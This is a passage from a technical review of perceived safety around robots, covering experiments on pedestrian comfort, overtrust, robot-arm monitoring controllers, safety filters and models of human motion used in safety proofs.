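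Comfort ratings were also somewhat higher for the operator at 1.4 m/s than for the better automatic controller, though the difference was only borderline significant. The automatic robot passed at a similar distance, with a longer time to collision and a lower relative speed. Jafari and colleagues think that pedestrians preferred the operator's smoother driving, but they concede that nobody yet knows which features make a robot's movement seem smooth.

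The second study, *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), tested both automatic controllers with and without a two-second prediction of the pedestrian's movement. Ten male volunteers, most in their early twenties, completed 200 trials in a corridor 3.2 m wide. Prediction made no significant difference to any of their ratings. The controllers based on time to collision slowed the robot early and almost stopped it just before it reached the pedestrian. Some volunteers took the near-stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort. Comfort ratings were similar for all four versions, so the near-stop can't have bothered everyone, but the robot's caution clearly made some volunteers uneasy.

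The volunteers had answered a notice in a mechanical engineering department and already trusted mobile robots, so people in a hospital or shopping centre might react differently. They also expected the robot and could watch it approach over about 30 m. Someone who meets a robot at a blind corner has much less time to judge what it will do.

### Predictability and control

In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways a robot can be easy to understand. It is transparent if people can tell what it is doing and why, and predictable if they can tell what it will do next. They cite an experiment in which people felt safer when an approaching robot used its gaze as a social signal, and another in which pedestrians felt safer around a self-driving car with an external display.

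The quiz experiment tested predictability and control more directly. Pepper behaved normally for the first four questions and then in four different ways, for about four questions each. Participants rated it after each part:

| What the robot did | Safety (1–5) | Control (1–8) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved normally | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Made disparaging remarks about every answer | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
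| Behaved unpredictably | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Came close and kept demanding an answer | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Stopped responding and marked right answers wrong | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

In the unpredictable part, the robot announced an error, appeared to sleep for 30 seconds, drove up to the participant while sounding an alarm, and opened and closed its hands. Participants felt only slightly less safe than before, and the difference was not statistically significant. They felt much less safe when the robot pestered them for answers or failed to understand them. The robot came within about 0.6 m in both the unpredictable and the pestering parts, so closeness alone doesn't explain the lower ratings.

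Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerate odd behaviour if it is brief and does not interfere with the task. That may not hold for a machine that could injure them. Pepper, the robot in the study, is small and rounded and was asking quiz questions. An industrial arm that moved without warning would probably worry people more. Participants also knew that an experimenter could step in, and several said this made them comfortable.

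Participants' safety ratings correlated strongly with comfort (0.78), control (0.72) and trust (0.67), partly because the safety questionnaire also asked whether they felt comfortable and in control and whether the robot was reliable. The normal part of the session always came first, so some of the later decline may reflect boredom or irritation with a long session.

The demanding robot lowered both ratings more than the disparaging one did, which is a stronger reason to think that control matters. Many participants also said they could not tell whether the unresponsive robot had failed or their English was at fault. If the robot had made clear at once that it could not hear them, they would have known what was wrong and might have felt safer. It explained this at the end of that part, but many participants seemed not to notice.

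### Personality and experience

In the quiz experiment, participants who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to experience anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56) and less in control (−0.74). Men felt safer (3.67 out of 5 on average) than women (3.06), but there were only ten men and 17 women, so a few individuals could have changed the result. The larger NIOSH study found no effect of age, sex, work experience or experience with robots on any of its measures. Only nine of its 56 participants had worked with robots, so it could not have detected a small effect of that experience.

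A person's attitude toward robots may matter more than their sex. In three of the experiments by Molan and colleagues, people who disliked the idea of being near robots also tended to rate the robots in the videos as more dangerous, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55.

Familiarity can change perceived safety within a single session. Over the 18 trials of the NIOSH study, surprise fell and trust rose, although fear hardly changed. The taxonomy by Akalin and colleagues cites a study in which people who had experience with robots let robots come closer. Most experiments last no more than an hour or two and use people who have rarely encountered a robot, so their results apply better to workers who are new to robots than to those who have worked with them for months.

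### How these factors compare with a proof

Speed and distance affect both how safe a robot seems to a person and whether it can be proved safe. The proof also depends on the sensors' delay and the strength of the brakes, which people cannot see. With stronger brakes, the same guarantee would hold at a shorter distance, but a person would notice only that the robot came closer and braked harder.

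A comfortable distance can also be much shorter than a provably safe one. The operator-driven robot in Taiwan passed people at 2.8 m/s, about a metre away, and their median comfort rating was 4 out of 5. If it had braked like the mobile robot in the earlier example, it would have needed 3 seconds to stop. A person moving at 2 m/s could cover 6 m in that time, so proving passive safety would have required six times the distance. The pedestrians presumably felt comfortable because they did not intend to step into its path.

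A worst-case proof allows for anything the person might do next, whether or not she can predict the robot's movements. Predictability therefore matters to her but doesn't affect the proof. The same is usually true of smoothness, as with the delivery cart's two filters. The next section describes experiments that compare controllers with equal guarantees.

The safety proof also usually leaves out the worker's control over the robot. Hand guiding is an exception, because the worker can stop the robot herself. In the other collaborative modes, the robot's control system determines when it slows down, and a worker may not know whether it has detected her. A light that turned on when the sensors detected her might make her feel safer, though it wouldn't change the proof.

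### Trusting a robot too much

While some people feel less safe around a robot than they are, others overtrust it, relying on it more than its performance justifies. A high trust rating alone does not show overtrust. Participants in the NIOSH study gave their robot trust ratings of more than 90 out of 100, but it had done its job in every trial. To detect overtrust, researchers have to give people a reason to doubt the robot and see whether they still rely on it.

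In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it did this badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they knew.

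The experiment is ten years old, and its robot was far simpler than today's. It also has a weakness, since the participants had volunteered for a university study and may have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers not to put them in real danger.

Later evidence from the quiz experiment shows, by contrast, that people do notice a robot's failures and mark it down. When Pepper stopped understanding its partners, their trust fell from 85.6 to 43.0 out of 100. Akalin and colleagues had also expected early failures to do more damage than late ones, but found no difference. The drop in trust does not refute the evacuation result, because the quiz players only had to give a rating. People in a smoky corridor had to decide quickly, and they may have followed a robot they would have rated poorly because it was offering a way out.

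Feeling safe can also make people take more risks. Molan and colleagues mention research in which crash rates rose after new drivers learned to handle skids, possibly because the training made them overconfident. A robot with a formal guarantee could have a similar effect. If a worker believes the arm will always stop in time, she may reach past it faster than the 2.0 m/s assumed in its proof.

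## Equal guarantees that feel different

Two controllers can give a person the same guarantee and still feel different to work beside. Pereira and colleagues compared two such controllers on their small robot arm. One used a monitored stop with a fixed zone, and the other used their verified form of speed and separation monitoring. Both assumed the same top speed for people, used the same braking manoeuvre, and ensured that the arm would be at rest before any contact.

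### Twelve trials beside a robot arm

The 28 participants were between 22 and 30 years old and had little or no experience with robots. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to verified monitoring and 13 to the monitored stop. The experimenter who dealt with the participants did not know which controller each person had.

Each participant assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle on a table outside the arm's workspace. The pieces lay at the base of the arm, and participants had to fetch them one at a time, entering the workspace each time. Meanwhile, the arm moved out and back at up to 0.43 m/s, at one of three positions chosen at random. Everyone completed four trials on each of three non-consecutive days.

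The researchers timed how long each participant took and how much time the arm lost by slowing down or stopping. All the figures below are medians.

| | Verified monitoring | Monitored stop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot idle time, trials 1–4 | 37.1 s | 59.5 s |
| Robot idle time, trials 9–12 | 35.1 s | 55.5 s |
| Robot idle time, all trials | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Human completion time, trials 1–4 | 146.6 s | 148.1 s |
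| Human completion time, trials 9–12 | 124.2 s | 117.0 s |
| Human completion time, all trials | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

With verified monitoring, the arm lost about 20 seconds less per trial, and this advantage lasted all three days. One participant in this group reported taking pieces from the side opposite the arm. This strategy helps only if the arm can keep working while someone is in its workspace. The participants themselves were not significantly faster with either controller, although both groups sped up with practice.

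The researchers measured perceived safety by asking participants whether they felt safe working with the robot, trusted it not to harm them, and trusted it to do the right thing at the right time. After one trial, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). After twelve trials, perceived safety had risen in both groups, but it was higher with the monitored stop (p = 0.01), even though that controller wasted more of the robot's time.

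The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The groups were small, and Pereira and colleagues give no average safety scores, so we don't know how large the difference was. The result also comes from one of nine significance tests on the questionnaires, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

The questions about comfort, satisfaction and general trust didn't help explain the difference in perceived safety either, because participants' answers within each group of questions were too inconsistent for the researchers to combine into a score. The comfort answers might otherwise have explained it, since two of those questions were about whether the robot moved too fast or came too close.

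### Why the more cautious arm may have felt safer

Pereira and colleagues suggest that the monitored stop felt safer because the arm stopped earlier and further away. It began to brake when a participant was still 37 cm outside the box that enclosed its workspace, so it had stopped by the time she reached in. With verified monitoring, the arm could still be moving slowly while her hand was among the puzzle pieces. The researchers also cite a virtual-reality study of construction work in which people felt safer when a fence separated them from the robot.

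The experiment cannot show whether distance or stopping caused the difference, because the monitored stop changed both. Separating the two effects would require a third controller, such as one that slowed the arm to a crawl at the distance where the monitored stop halted it.

People may also need longer to get used to verified monitoring. Six of the 15 people who worked with it said they needed more time to adapt to the robot's behaviour, compared with one of the 13 in the other group. Pereira and colleagues think more training might make people feel completely safe with it. But the gap in perceived safety was significant only after the twelfth trial, so three days of practice were evidently not enough to close it.

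The arm may also have been harder to predict under verified monitoring. Its speed then depends on where the arm and the person are and how quickly the arm can stop at that moment, whereas with a fixed zone it stops whenever someone crosses the same line.

*Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, by Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, reports an experiment on this kind of irregularity. Participants slid a stylus across a table to a target line once a second while a robot arm moved a padded stick back and forth beside them. In one session, the stick came right up to the participant's natural path on every stroke. In two other sessions, its closest point varied, by up to 4 cm in one and 8 cm in the other, so on average it stayed further away.

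The 18 participants in the analysis moved their hands aside by an average of 41 mm for the regular robot, 53 mm for the slightly irregular one and 60 mm for the most irregular one. Distance alone does not explain this pattern, because the regular robot's stick was the one that always came close. The difference between the regular and most irregular robots was statistically significant, but participants' ratings of anxiety, happiness and control did not differ significantly between the sessions. The researchers had also told participants not to bump into the robot, so some of the extra distance may have been a precaution rather than a sign of discomfort.

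This explanation fits the jigsaw study only partly. Pereira and colleagues also asked whether the robot's movements were confusing, surprising or easy to comprehend, and found no significant difference between the groups after the first trial or the last. Some people did misunderstand the arm. One participant with verified monitoring thought the arm would speed up after a delay to make up for lost time.

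Most participants liked having the robot wait for them. Only three of the 28 disagreed that they felt safer when it waited, and only one in each group found the waiting annoying. But the waiting didn't delay them, because they could finish the jigsaw without the arm. The extra 20 seconds would delay a worker who needed the arm to hand her the next part, and she might feel differently about the waiting.

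### Efficiency without coming closer

A robot can also both save time and feel safer. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a standard robot with one that adapted its movements to the person working beside it. With the adaptive robot, participants finished the task 5.57 per cent faster, and the robot was idle 17.3 per cent less. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable.

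This seems to contradict the jigsaw study, in which people felt less safe with the more efficient controller. The results probably differ because the two robots saved time in different ways. The adaptive robot kept 15.1 per cent further from the person on average, while the arm with verified monitoring saved time by continuing to work when the person was close. Both results are consistent with people feeling safer when a robot keeps its distance, whether or not it gets more done.

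Designers could combine the two approaches. Pereira and colleagues point out that the program planning their robot arm's path could learn from the person's movements and choose a path that avoids her. The verified controller would still check every movement, so a wrong prediction might slow the arm but would not weaken the guarantee.

### When stopping makes people uneasy

A stop seems to be less welcome when the robot is in someone's way. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people walked along a corridor towards a mobile robot that a person was secretly controlling. The robot stopped at a set distance, drove along one side at a constant speed, or started in the middle and moved aside. Participants generally rated the robot lowest when it stopped.

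The alternatives also made some participants uneasy. When the robot drove steadily along one side, some worried that it might suddenly change position. When it waited until it was only 4 m or 2 m away to move aside, the abrupt movement made people feel less safe. Moving aside early may therefore be the best of these patterns, although this was only a pilot study with ten people.

In the survey *Robots in the City* (2026), a man in his twenties gave a similar reason for feeling unsafe, saying that a robot on a very narrow road seemed to be blocking the way. He was only one of the 15 people who explained their judgements, and others worried more about malfunctions, or about not knowing where a robot would go or what it was for.

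People may also dislike a robot that stops only some of the time. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of encounters with the four-legged robot Spot, one participant noticed that it sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped, and thought this inconsistency might scare people. Another felt less comfortable near the robot after it seemed to stumble. A worst-case controller can easily seem inconsistent too, because it may stop for one person and continue past another due to a small difference in distance that neither can see.

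Pagliarani and colleagues note that hesitation is ambiguous because a robot may hesitate when it is being cautious, giving way or planning a new route, or when something has failed. Some pedestrians in the Taiwanese corridor experiment read a robot's near-stop as hesitation and felt less comfortable.

This may explain why a stop reassured people at the arm's workspace but not in the corridor. When the arm stopped, participants could reach in, and after a few trials they knew it would stay still until they left. When a robot stops in a corridor, the person has to work out how to get past it and whether it will start moving as they pass. The studies also used different robots and methods, so this remains a guess until someone tests it directly.

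### Adding comfort without weakening the proof

A safety proof sets a minimum distance and a maximum speed. A robot that stays further away or moves more slowly usually still satisfies the proof, so designers can add a wider margin for comfort. When the verified arm needs 170 milliseconds to stop, its controller enlarges each shape that represents the person by 36.4 cm. If the designers added another 20 cm, the arm would slow down earlier and lose more time, but the larger shapes would also cover a person moving at 3.1 m/s instead of the 2.0 m/s the designers assumed.

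Pereira and colleagues suggest that gentler braking might seem less threatening, but the robot would take longer to stop. If the longest stop took 348 milliseconds instead of 174, the safety distance would rise from 37.2 cm to 72 cm.

Designers can mostly avoid this problem by keeping the hard stop as the fail-safe manoeuvre and slowing the robot gently before a hard stop is needed. The proof requires only that the hard stop is always available. *Safety with Agency* describes a related approach called filter-aware planning, in which the robot's planner predicts when its safety filter would intervene and changes the plan to avoid a sudden override.

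The mobile robot from the earlier example shows how little hard braking a worst-case guarantee may need. Its required clearance at speed *v* was

$$D = 0.4 + 2.2v + 0.5v^2$$

Suppose the robot always drives as fast as this rule permits, towards a person who is approaching at speed *w*. The gap between them shrinks at *v* + *w*. To keep the clearance exactly equal to *D*, the robot has to slow down at a rate of

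$$a = \frac{v+w}{2.2+v}$$

At 1 m/s, this rate is 0.31 m/s² if the person is standing still and 0.63 m/s² if she walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. It reaches 0.94 m/s², almost all that the robot's brakes can deliver, only if she rushes at the robot at 2 m/s, the highest speed the proof allows for. The guarantee is therefore not the cause if a robot like this lurches to a halt in front of someone standing still.

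Smoother motion is difficult to test in isolation. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving using Linear or Slow in, Slow out Velocity Profiles* (2020) compared a cleaning robot that changed speed gradually at the start and end of each movement with one that changed speed at a constant rate. The study found hints of a difference in how predictable the robot seemed and how calm people felt. But this may be because the robot got stuck 17 out of 76 times with the gradual profile and only 4 out of 76 with the other.

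### Showing what the robot will do

Designers can also make a robot's movements easier to interpret. Researchers distinguish predictable motion, which matches what a person expects when she already knows the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets her work out the goal quickly. An arm reaching for the left of two boxes might take a straight path, which is predictable, or swing out to the left first, which makes its target obvious sooner.

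Pagliarani and colleagues express legibility as a weighted average:

$$M = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\,\ell(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}$$

Here *ℓ*(*t*) is the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal after watching until time *t*, and *T* is when the movement ends. The weight *w*(*t*) decreases over time, so a robot scores higher if it reveals its goal early.

Suppose the arm takes 2 seconds to reach the left box, and the weight falls steadily from 2 to 0. With the straight path, the observer is undecided for the first second (*ℓ* = 0.5) and then 90 per cent sure, which gives a legibility of 0.60. With the wider path, she is 90 per cent sure after half a second, and the legibility is 0.73.

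In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. Motion planned only to be functional could harm coordination, which made the task less efficient and gave people a worse impression of the collaboration. But Pagliarani and colleagues warn that exaggerating a movement to make it more legible can make it less predictable. A wide swing may help a worker see which box the arm is heading for but startle her if it comes towards her.

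Lights, sounds and screens can also show what the robot is doing. Pereira and colleagues propose a signal that the system is tracking the worker, a screen that shows how the system represents her, and a light that indicates when the arm is slowing down because of her. The light might prevent misunderstandings like those in the jigsaw study. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that such signals should support clear movement, not make up for confusing movement.

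None of this changes the proof, as long as the safety controller still checks every movement. A legible path may take the arm closer to the worker than a direct one would, in which case the controller will slow the arm down. The signals also have to be reliable. If a "tracking" light stays on after the sensors have lost her, she may stand closer than is safe.

### Filters that step in gradually

*Safety with Agency* compares two safety filters in a racing simulator, where a person drives and the filter corrects dangerous steering, acceleration or braking. The first is a last-resort filter, which takes over completely at the boundary of the safe set, much like the delivery cart's switching filter. The second is the paper's own Human-Centered Safety Filter, which intervenes earlier and changes the driver's input as little as possible:

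$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{human}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x)$$

*V*(*x*) is again the worst margin still to come if the car acts as safely as possible, and *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the worst margin if it takes action *u* first. *γ*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the fraction of the present margin that the next action must preserve. If *V* is 2 m and *γ* is 0.9, the next action must preserve a margin of at least 1.8 m, and the one after that at least 1.62 m, so the margin never falls below zero.

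With an exact *V*, both filters would keep the car inside the same largest safe set, so they would give the same guarantee and differ only in how they intervened. In the experiment, both used the same neural network to approximate *Q*, so neither was provably safe, but both relied on the same estimate of danger. This makes it fairer to compare how the two styles of intervention feel.

Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. The three groups had similar average driving experience. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to race a computer-controlled opponent round a simulated Silverstone circuit. They drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, then another five minutes without help. The researchers told all participants that they might receive assistance in the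 second session. On-screen arrows showed when a filter was intervening and by how much.

| | Human-centred filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, but its drivers felt significantly more in control. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied with it, and the car's measured motion was less jerky. Drivers with no filter gave the highest ratings for control and smoothness, but these were not significantly higher than the human-centred group's.

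The two filters did not differ significantly in accidents or in drivers' confidence that they could drive safely. The gradual filter clearly improved people's sense of control and comfort, but the study does not establish that it made them feel safer than the last-resort filter did. People in a simulator feel no acceleration and cannot be injured, so the difference in confidence might be larger in a real car.

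The human-centred filter preserves a driver's control by staying close to what she is already doing. A worker beside an autonomous arm isn't steering it, so the filter would stay close to the arm's task controller instead. The worker might still benefit from the gentler corrections, but they would not give her any more control.

The smoothness may not fully carry over to an arm either. The researchers expected the filter to produce smooth motion partly because people can only turn a wheel or press a pedal so fast. If an arm's task controller produces jerky commands, a filter that stays close to them may produce jerky motion. The designers would then need to smooth the task controller's commands too.

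### Fitting a safety measure to the person

Even a well-designed robot will frighten some people more than others. Pandey and colleagues try to account for this with *ρ*, the exponent in the safety score introduced at the beginning. The exponent rescales a physical score based on distance, speed and braking, and is higher for warier people.

The 61 participants in their evacuation experiment had an average age of 20. In each of six trials, the robot travelled along an 11 m route, driving itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s or following an operator's commands at 0.5 m/s. It carried 31 participants, who played casualties, while the other 30 watched as bystanders. After each trial, participants rated how safe they had felt at different stages. The researchers then chose the *ρ* for each person that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and these ratings.

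| | Casualties | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Average *ρ* | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Average fitted score (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Average rating of overall safety (1–7) | 4.23 | 5.46 |

The fitted scores correlated moderately with participants' ratings of overall safety, at 0.51 for casualties and 0.45 for bystanders. These correlations suggest that the formula explains part of how safe people felt but leaves much unexplained.

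Pandey and colleagues interpret the casualties' lower *ρ* to mean that they felt safer, perhaps because they expected the robot to come close. But the casualties rated their safety lower than the bystanders did, and Pandey and colleagues also conclude that the bystanders felt safer. The two findings are compatible if *ρ* measures how a person's rating compares with a physical score based only on distance and speed. For example, a *ρ* of 0.29 raises a physical score of 0.57 to 0.85. A casualty with that *ρ* feels much safer than expected from the robot's closeness, but may still feel less safe than a bystander who is further away.

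The results on repeated exposure are harder to reconcile. Each participant experienced every way of driving the robot twice. Pandey and colleagues report that casualties felt less safe the second time, based on a drop in their average fitted score from 0.88 to 0.83. But the casualties' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, and the caption to the fitted scores describes perceived safety as stable. The bystanders' scores and ratings hardly changed.

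The casualties' own ratings are the better evidence because they directly record how safe people said they felt. According to the paper, each person's *ρ* is estimated from all three ways of driving together. If *ρ* also stayed the same across both trials, the fitted score could change only when the robot's distance or speed changed, and would not reflect any change in the person's feelings. Unless the paper printed the ratings in the wrong order, casualties felt safer the second time. This would agree with the jigsaw study, where perceived safety rose in both groups.

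Experience with a robot doesn't always make it seem safer, though. In *Safe Spot*, people who had met the four-legged robot in person gave it a slightly lower average safety rating (3.3) than people who had only seen it in videos (3.5).

Pandey and colleagues also grouped participants by their fitted scores, in the hope that robots could adapt to a few types of people instead of measuring every individual. They found four groups of casualties and five of bystanders, plus one outlier in each role. But five of these nine groups had only two to four members, so another sample might well produce different groups.

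A robot could use *ρ* to choose a comfortable distance while a separate safety filter enforced the minimum distance required by the proof. Suppose the mobile robot from the earlier example drives at 1 m/s towards a person standing still and tries to keep its score at 0.8 or higher. With the distance limits given earlier, it would stay 3.55 m from someone with a *ρ* of 1 and 3.86 m from a warier person with a *ρ* of 2. For someone with a *ρ* of 0.29, the comfortable distance would be only 2.46 m, but the proof would still require 3.1 m. The robot must always keep the larger of the two distances, so *ρ* could make it stay farther from a wary person but could never let it come closer than the proof allows.

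This use of *ρ* is untested. Pandey and colleagues kept *ρ* at 1 during the experiment and calculated the personal values afterwards, so no participant met a robot that had adjusted to them. The robot would also need to learn a person's *ρ* before using it, which is easier with someone who works beside it every day than with a stranger in a corridor.

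## Narrowing the assumptions about people

The example robot needs 3.1 m of clearance at 1 m/s, and 2.4 m of that allows for a person who might rush at it from any direction. If its designers can rule out some of those movements, the same kind of proof lets the robot drive closer and faster. They might do so because measurements show that people don't move that way, because a particular person is behaving as a model predicts, because the robot will soon learn what she is doing, or because past predictions have rarely been far wrong. Each of these adds an assumption to the proof, and the guarantee holds only while people behave as assumed.

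### Measured limits of motion

Liu and colleagues start from a pedestrian's current position and velocity and compute two reachable sets. The first contains every position she could reach by accelerating at up to 0.6 m/s² in any direction. The second contains every position she could reach by moving at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction, with no limit on her acceleration. A pedestrian who obeys both limits must be in the overlap, so the robot only has to avoid that area, enlarged to fit a body 54 cm across.

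Suppose a woman walks past the example robot at 1.4 m/s. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a steady walk takes her 1.68 m. If she speeds up, slows down or turns as hard as the model allows, she ends up at most 0.43 m from where a steady walk would take her. Liu and colleagues also allow for errors of 0.1 m in her measured position and 0.1 m/s in her velocity, which increases that distance to about 0.65 m. Her reachable set is a circle with this radius and has an area of about 1.3 m², not counting the width of her body, compared with 18.1 m² if she could go in any direction at 2 m/s.

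The robot's gain depends on which way she is walking. If she walks straight toward the robot, she can still cover 2.1 m before it stops, so even with perfect measurements the required clearance falls only from 3.1 m to 2.8 m. If she walks away, her reachable set moves with her, and the robot can follow closely.

Average trip times in Liu and colleagues' simulated hall, described earlier, show a similar pattern when 60 pedestrians are present:

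| Robot's direction | Anyone may move at full speed in any direction | Fixed safety zone | Measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crowd | 108 s | 96 s | 26 s |
| Across the crowd | 114 s | 77 s | 38 s |
| Against the crowd | 520 s | 252 s | 159 s |

The robot travelled about the same distance in every case, so it saved time by stopping and slowing less. The simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot, which probably helped it under all three rules.

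The narrower guarantee is still a worst-case proof of passive safety, but only for people who stay within the limits. It does not cover a walker who stops abruptly. At the limit of 0.6 m/s², someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.3 seconds to stop, whereas a person whose phone rings may stop within a step or two. The model would let the example robot drive at 1 m/s half a metre behind a woman walking. If she stopped abruptly, the robot would hit her, because it needs 0.7 m to stop. Even if she kept walking, she might dislike having a robot so close behind her, but Liu and colleagues worked in simulation and could not ask people how they felt.

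They suggest two remedies. Designers could raise the limits, which would cover more behaviour but bring back some of the caution. Or the robot could switch to a more conservative model when it detects someone breaking the limits. Either way, the robot has to measure people's velocities, and Liu and colleagues thought in 2017 that tracking software was not yet accurate or reliable enough for this.

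### Confidence in a model of the person

People usually walk somewhere for a reason, and a robot that knows the likely destinations can predict their paths more closely than limits on acceleration allow. The prediction fails when someone has a destination that the designers didn't think of, or steps around an obstacle that the robot hasn't seen. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, therefore have the robot estimate how well its model fits the person in front of it. The model gives the probability of each action:

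$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Here *x* is the person's position, *u* is her next step, and *Q* measures how well that step serves her presumed goal. For a walker, *Q* is minus the sum of the step's length and the remaining distance to the goal. *β* is the robot's confidence in the model. Every step is equally likely if *β* is zero, but she almost certainly takes the most direct route if it is large.

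The robot holds a belief *b*(*β*) over several values of *β* and updates it with Bayes' rule after each step:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Suppose a woman can take a 1 m step in any of four directions, and her presumed goal is far ahead. *Q* is then about 1 lower for a step sideways than for a step ahead, and 2 lower for a step back. The robot considers two values, *β* = 2 (high confidence) and *β* = 0.1 (low confidence), and initially gives them equal probability. A step to the left has a probability of 0.105 with high confidence and 0.249 with low confidence. If she steps left, the probability of high confidence falls to 0.105/(0.105 + 0.249), or about 0.30.

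| What the robot has seen | Probability of high confidence | Next step ahead | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 53% | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| One step ahead | 74% | 64% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| One step left | 30% | 42% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Two steps left | 15% | 35% | 23% | 23% | 19% |

After she takes two steps to the left, the robot has learned only that its model fits her movements poorly, so it spreads its prediction over more of the floor and keeps clear of a larger area. It doesn't predict that she will keep going left. If she starts walking towards the goal again, its confidence in the model recovers.

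Fisac and colleagues tested the method by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared it with two versions in which the confidence was fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

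The remaining guarantee is probabilistic. The planner rejects any path on which the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent at any moment. It also uses a worst-case bound on how far wind and other disturbances can push the quadcopter off its path, so the only uncertainty in the calculation is about the person's movements. But the planner estimates a path's risk from its riskiest moment alone, so the chance of a collision over the whole path can exceed 1 per cent. If ten moments each have a 0.9 per cent chance, the path passes the test, although its total risk could be anywhere between 0.9 and 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method can underestimate the risk, and they rely on constant replanning to compensate.

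The planner also does not assume the worst when its confidence is low. In the four-direction example, a person who moves completely at random has about one chance in a thousand of taking five steps in a row towards the robot. This is well below 1 per cent, so the planner may ignore someone 5 m away who is walking straight at the robot. It will replan as she comes closer, but the calculation does not ensure that the robot will still have room to get out of her way.

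Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) put a recent version through a harder test in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They ran the calculation on a graphics processor, which can update the prediction for one person 125 times a second. They drove a real robot at up to 1.1 m/s around a 9.6 by 5.4 m room in which up to five people walked between goals.

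At first, the robot was too cautious around several people, because the predictions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by making the model treat fast movement as practically impossible for anyone standing still. The change would leave the robot unprepared for a person who suddenly sets off. They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed. When the route planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept following its previous one. The arm in the jigsaw study also continued with its old plan, but that plan ended in a stop that the controller had already verified. Lu and colleagues' robot had no such stop, and they propose adding reachability-based methods to strengthen its safety guarantees.

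### Whether the person is responding to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore the robot. On a road this makes the robot too cautious, since drivers often slow down to let another car in. Tian and colleagues therefore have the robot infer whether the other driver is a "leader", who expects the robot to adapt, or a "follower", who adapts to the robot. The robot estimates this role together with its confidence in the model. It then discards any future manoeuvre by the driver with a probability of 0.001 or less, and uses the hardest acceleration, braking and steering among the rest as the driver's limits in a Hamilton-Jacobi game. Traffic rules about reasonable driving can also narrow the set of manoeuvres, which the section on self-driving cars covers.

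A simulated robot car merged into a roundabout, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. The table shows how often the safety controller overrode the car's planner. No collisions occurred with either monitor.

| Simulated driver | Overrides with the full worst case | Overrides with narrowed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Responds as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Responds, but makes errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
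| Distracted, never changes acceleration or steering | 42.1 | 41.7 |

The model fitted a distracted driver badly, so the robot's confidence fell and the limits widened until the monitor behaved almost as it would under the full worst case. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and had the robot treat its model as fully reliable, 25 per cent of encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. When they kept the estimate but assumed that drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor intervened about as often as it did under the full worst case.

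The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The narrowed monitor marked a much smaller region as unsafe than the full worst case did, and it flagged significantly fewer interactions. Human drivers still broke its limits sometimes. Even when they gave the monitor the range of acceleration and steering that the driver actually used over the next two seconds, it was more cautious than people are. The replay suggests that the monitor would interfere less with ordinary driving, but it cannot be used to estimate how many crashes the monitor would prevent, because a recorded driver cannot respond to the robot.

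The robot keeps a worst-case guarantee here as long as the other driver stays within the current limits. Those limits change with every update, and the proof doesn't cover the change. When the limits widen, the robot may already be in a position that is unsafe under the new limits.

### Including what the robot will learn

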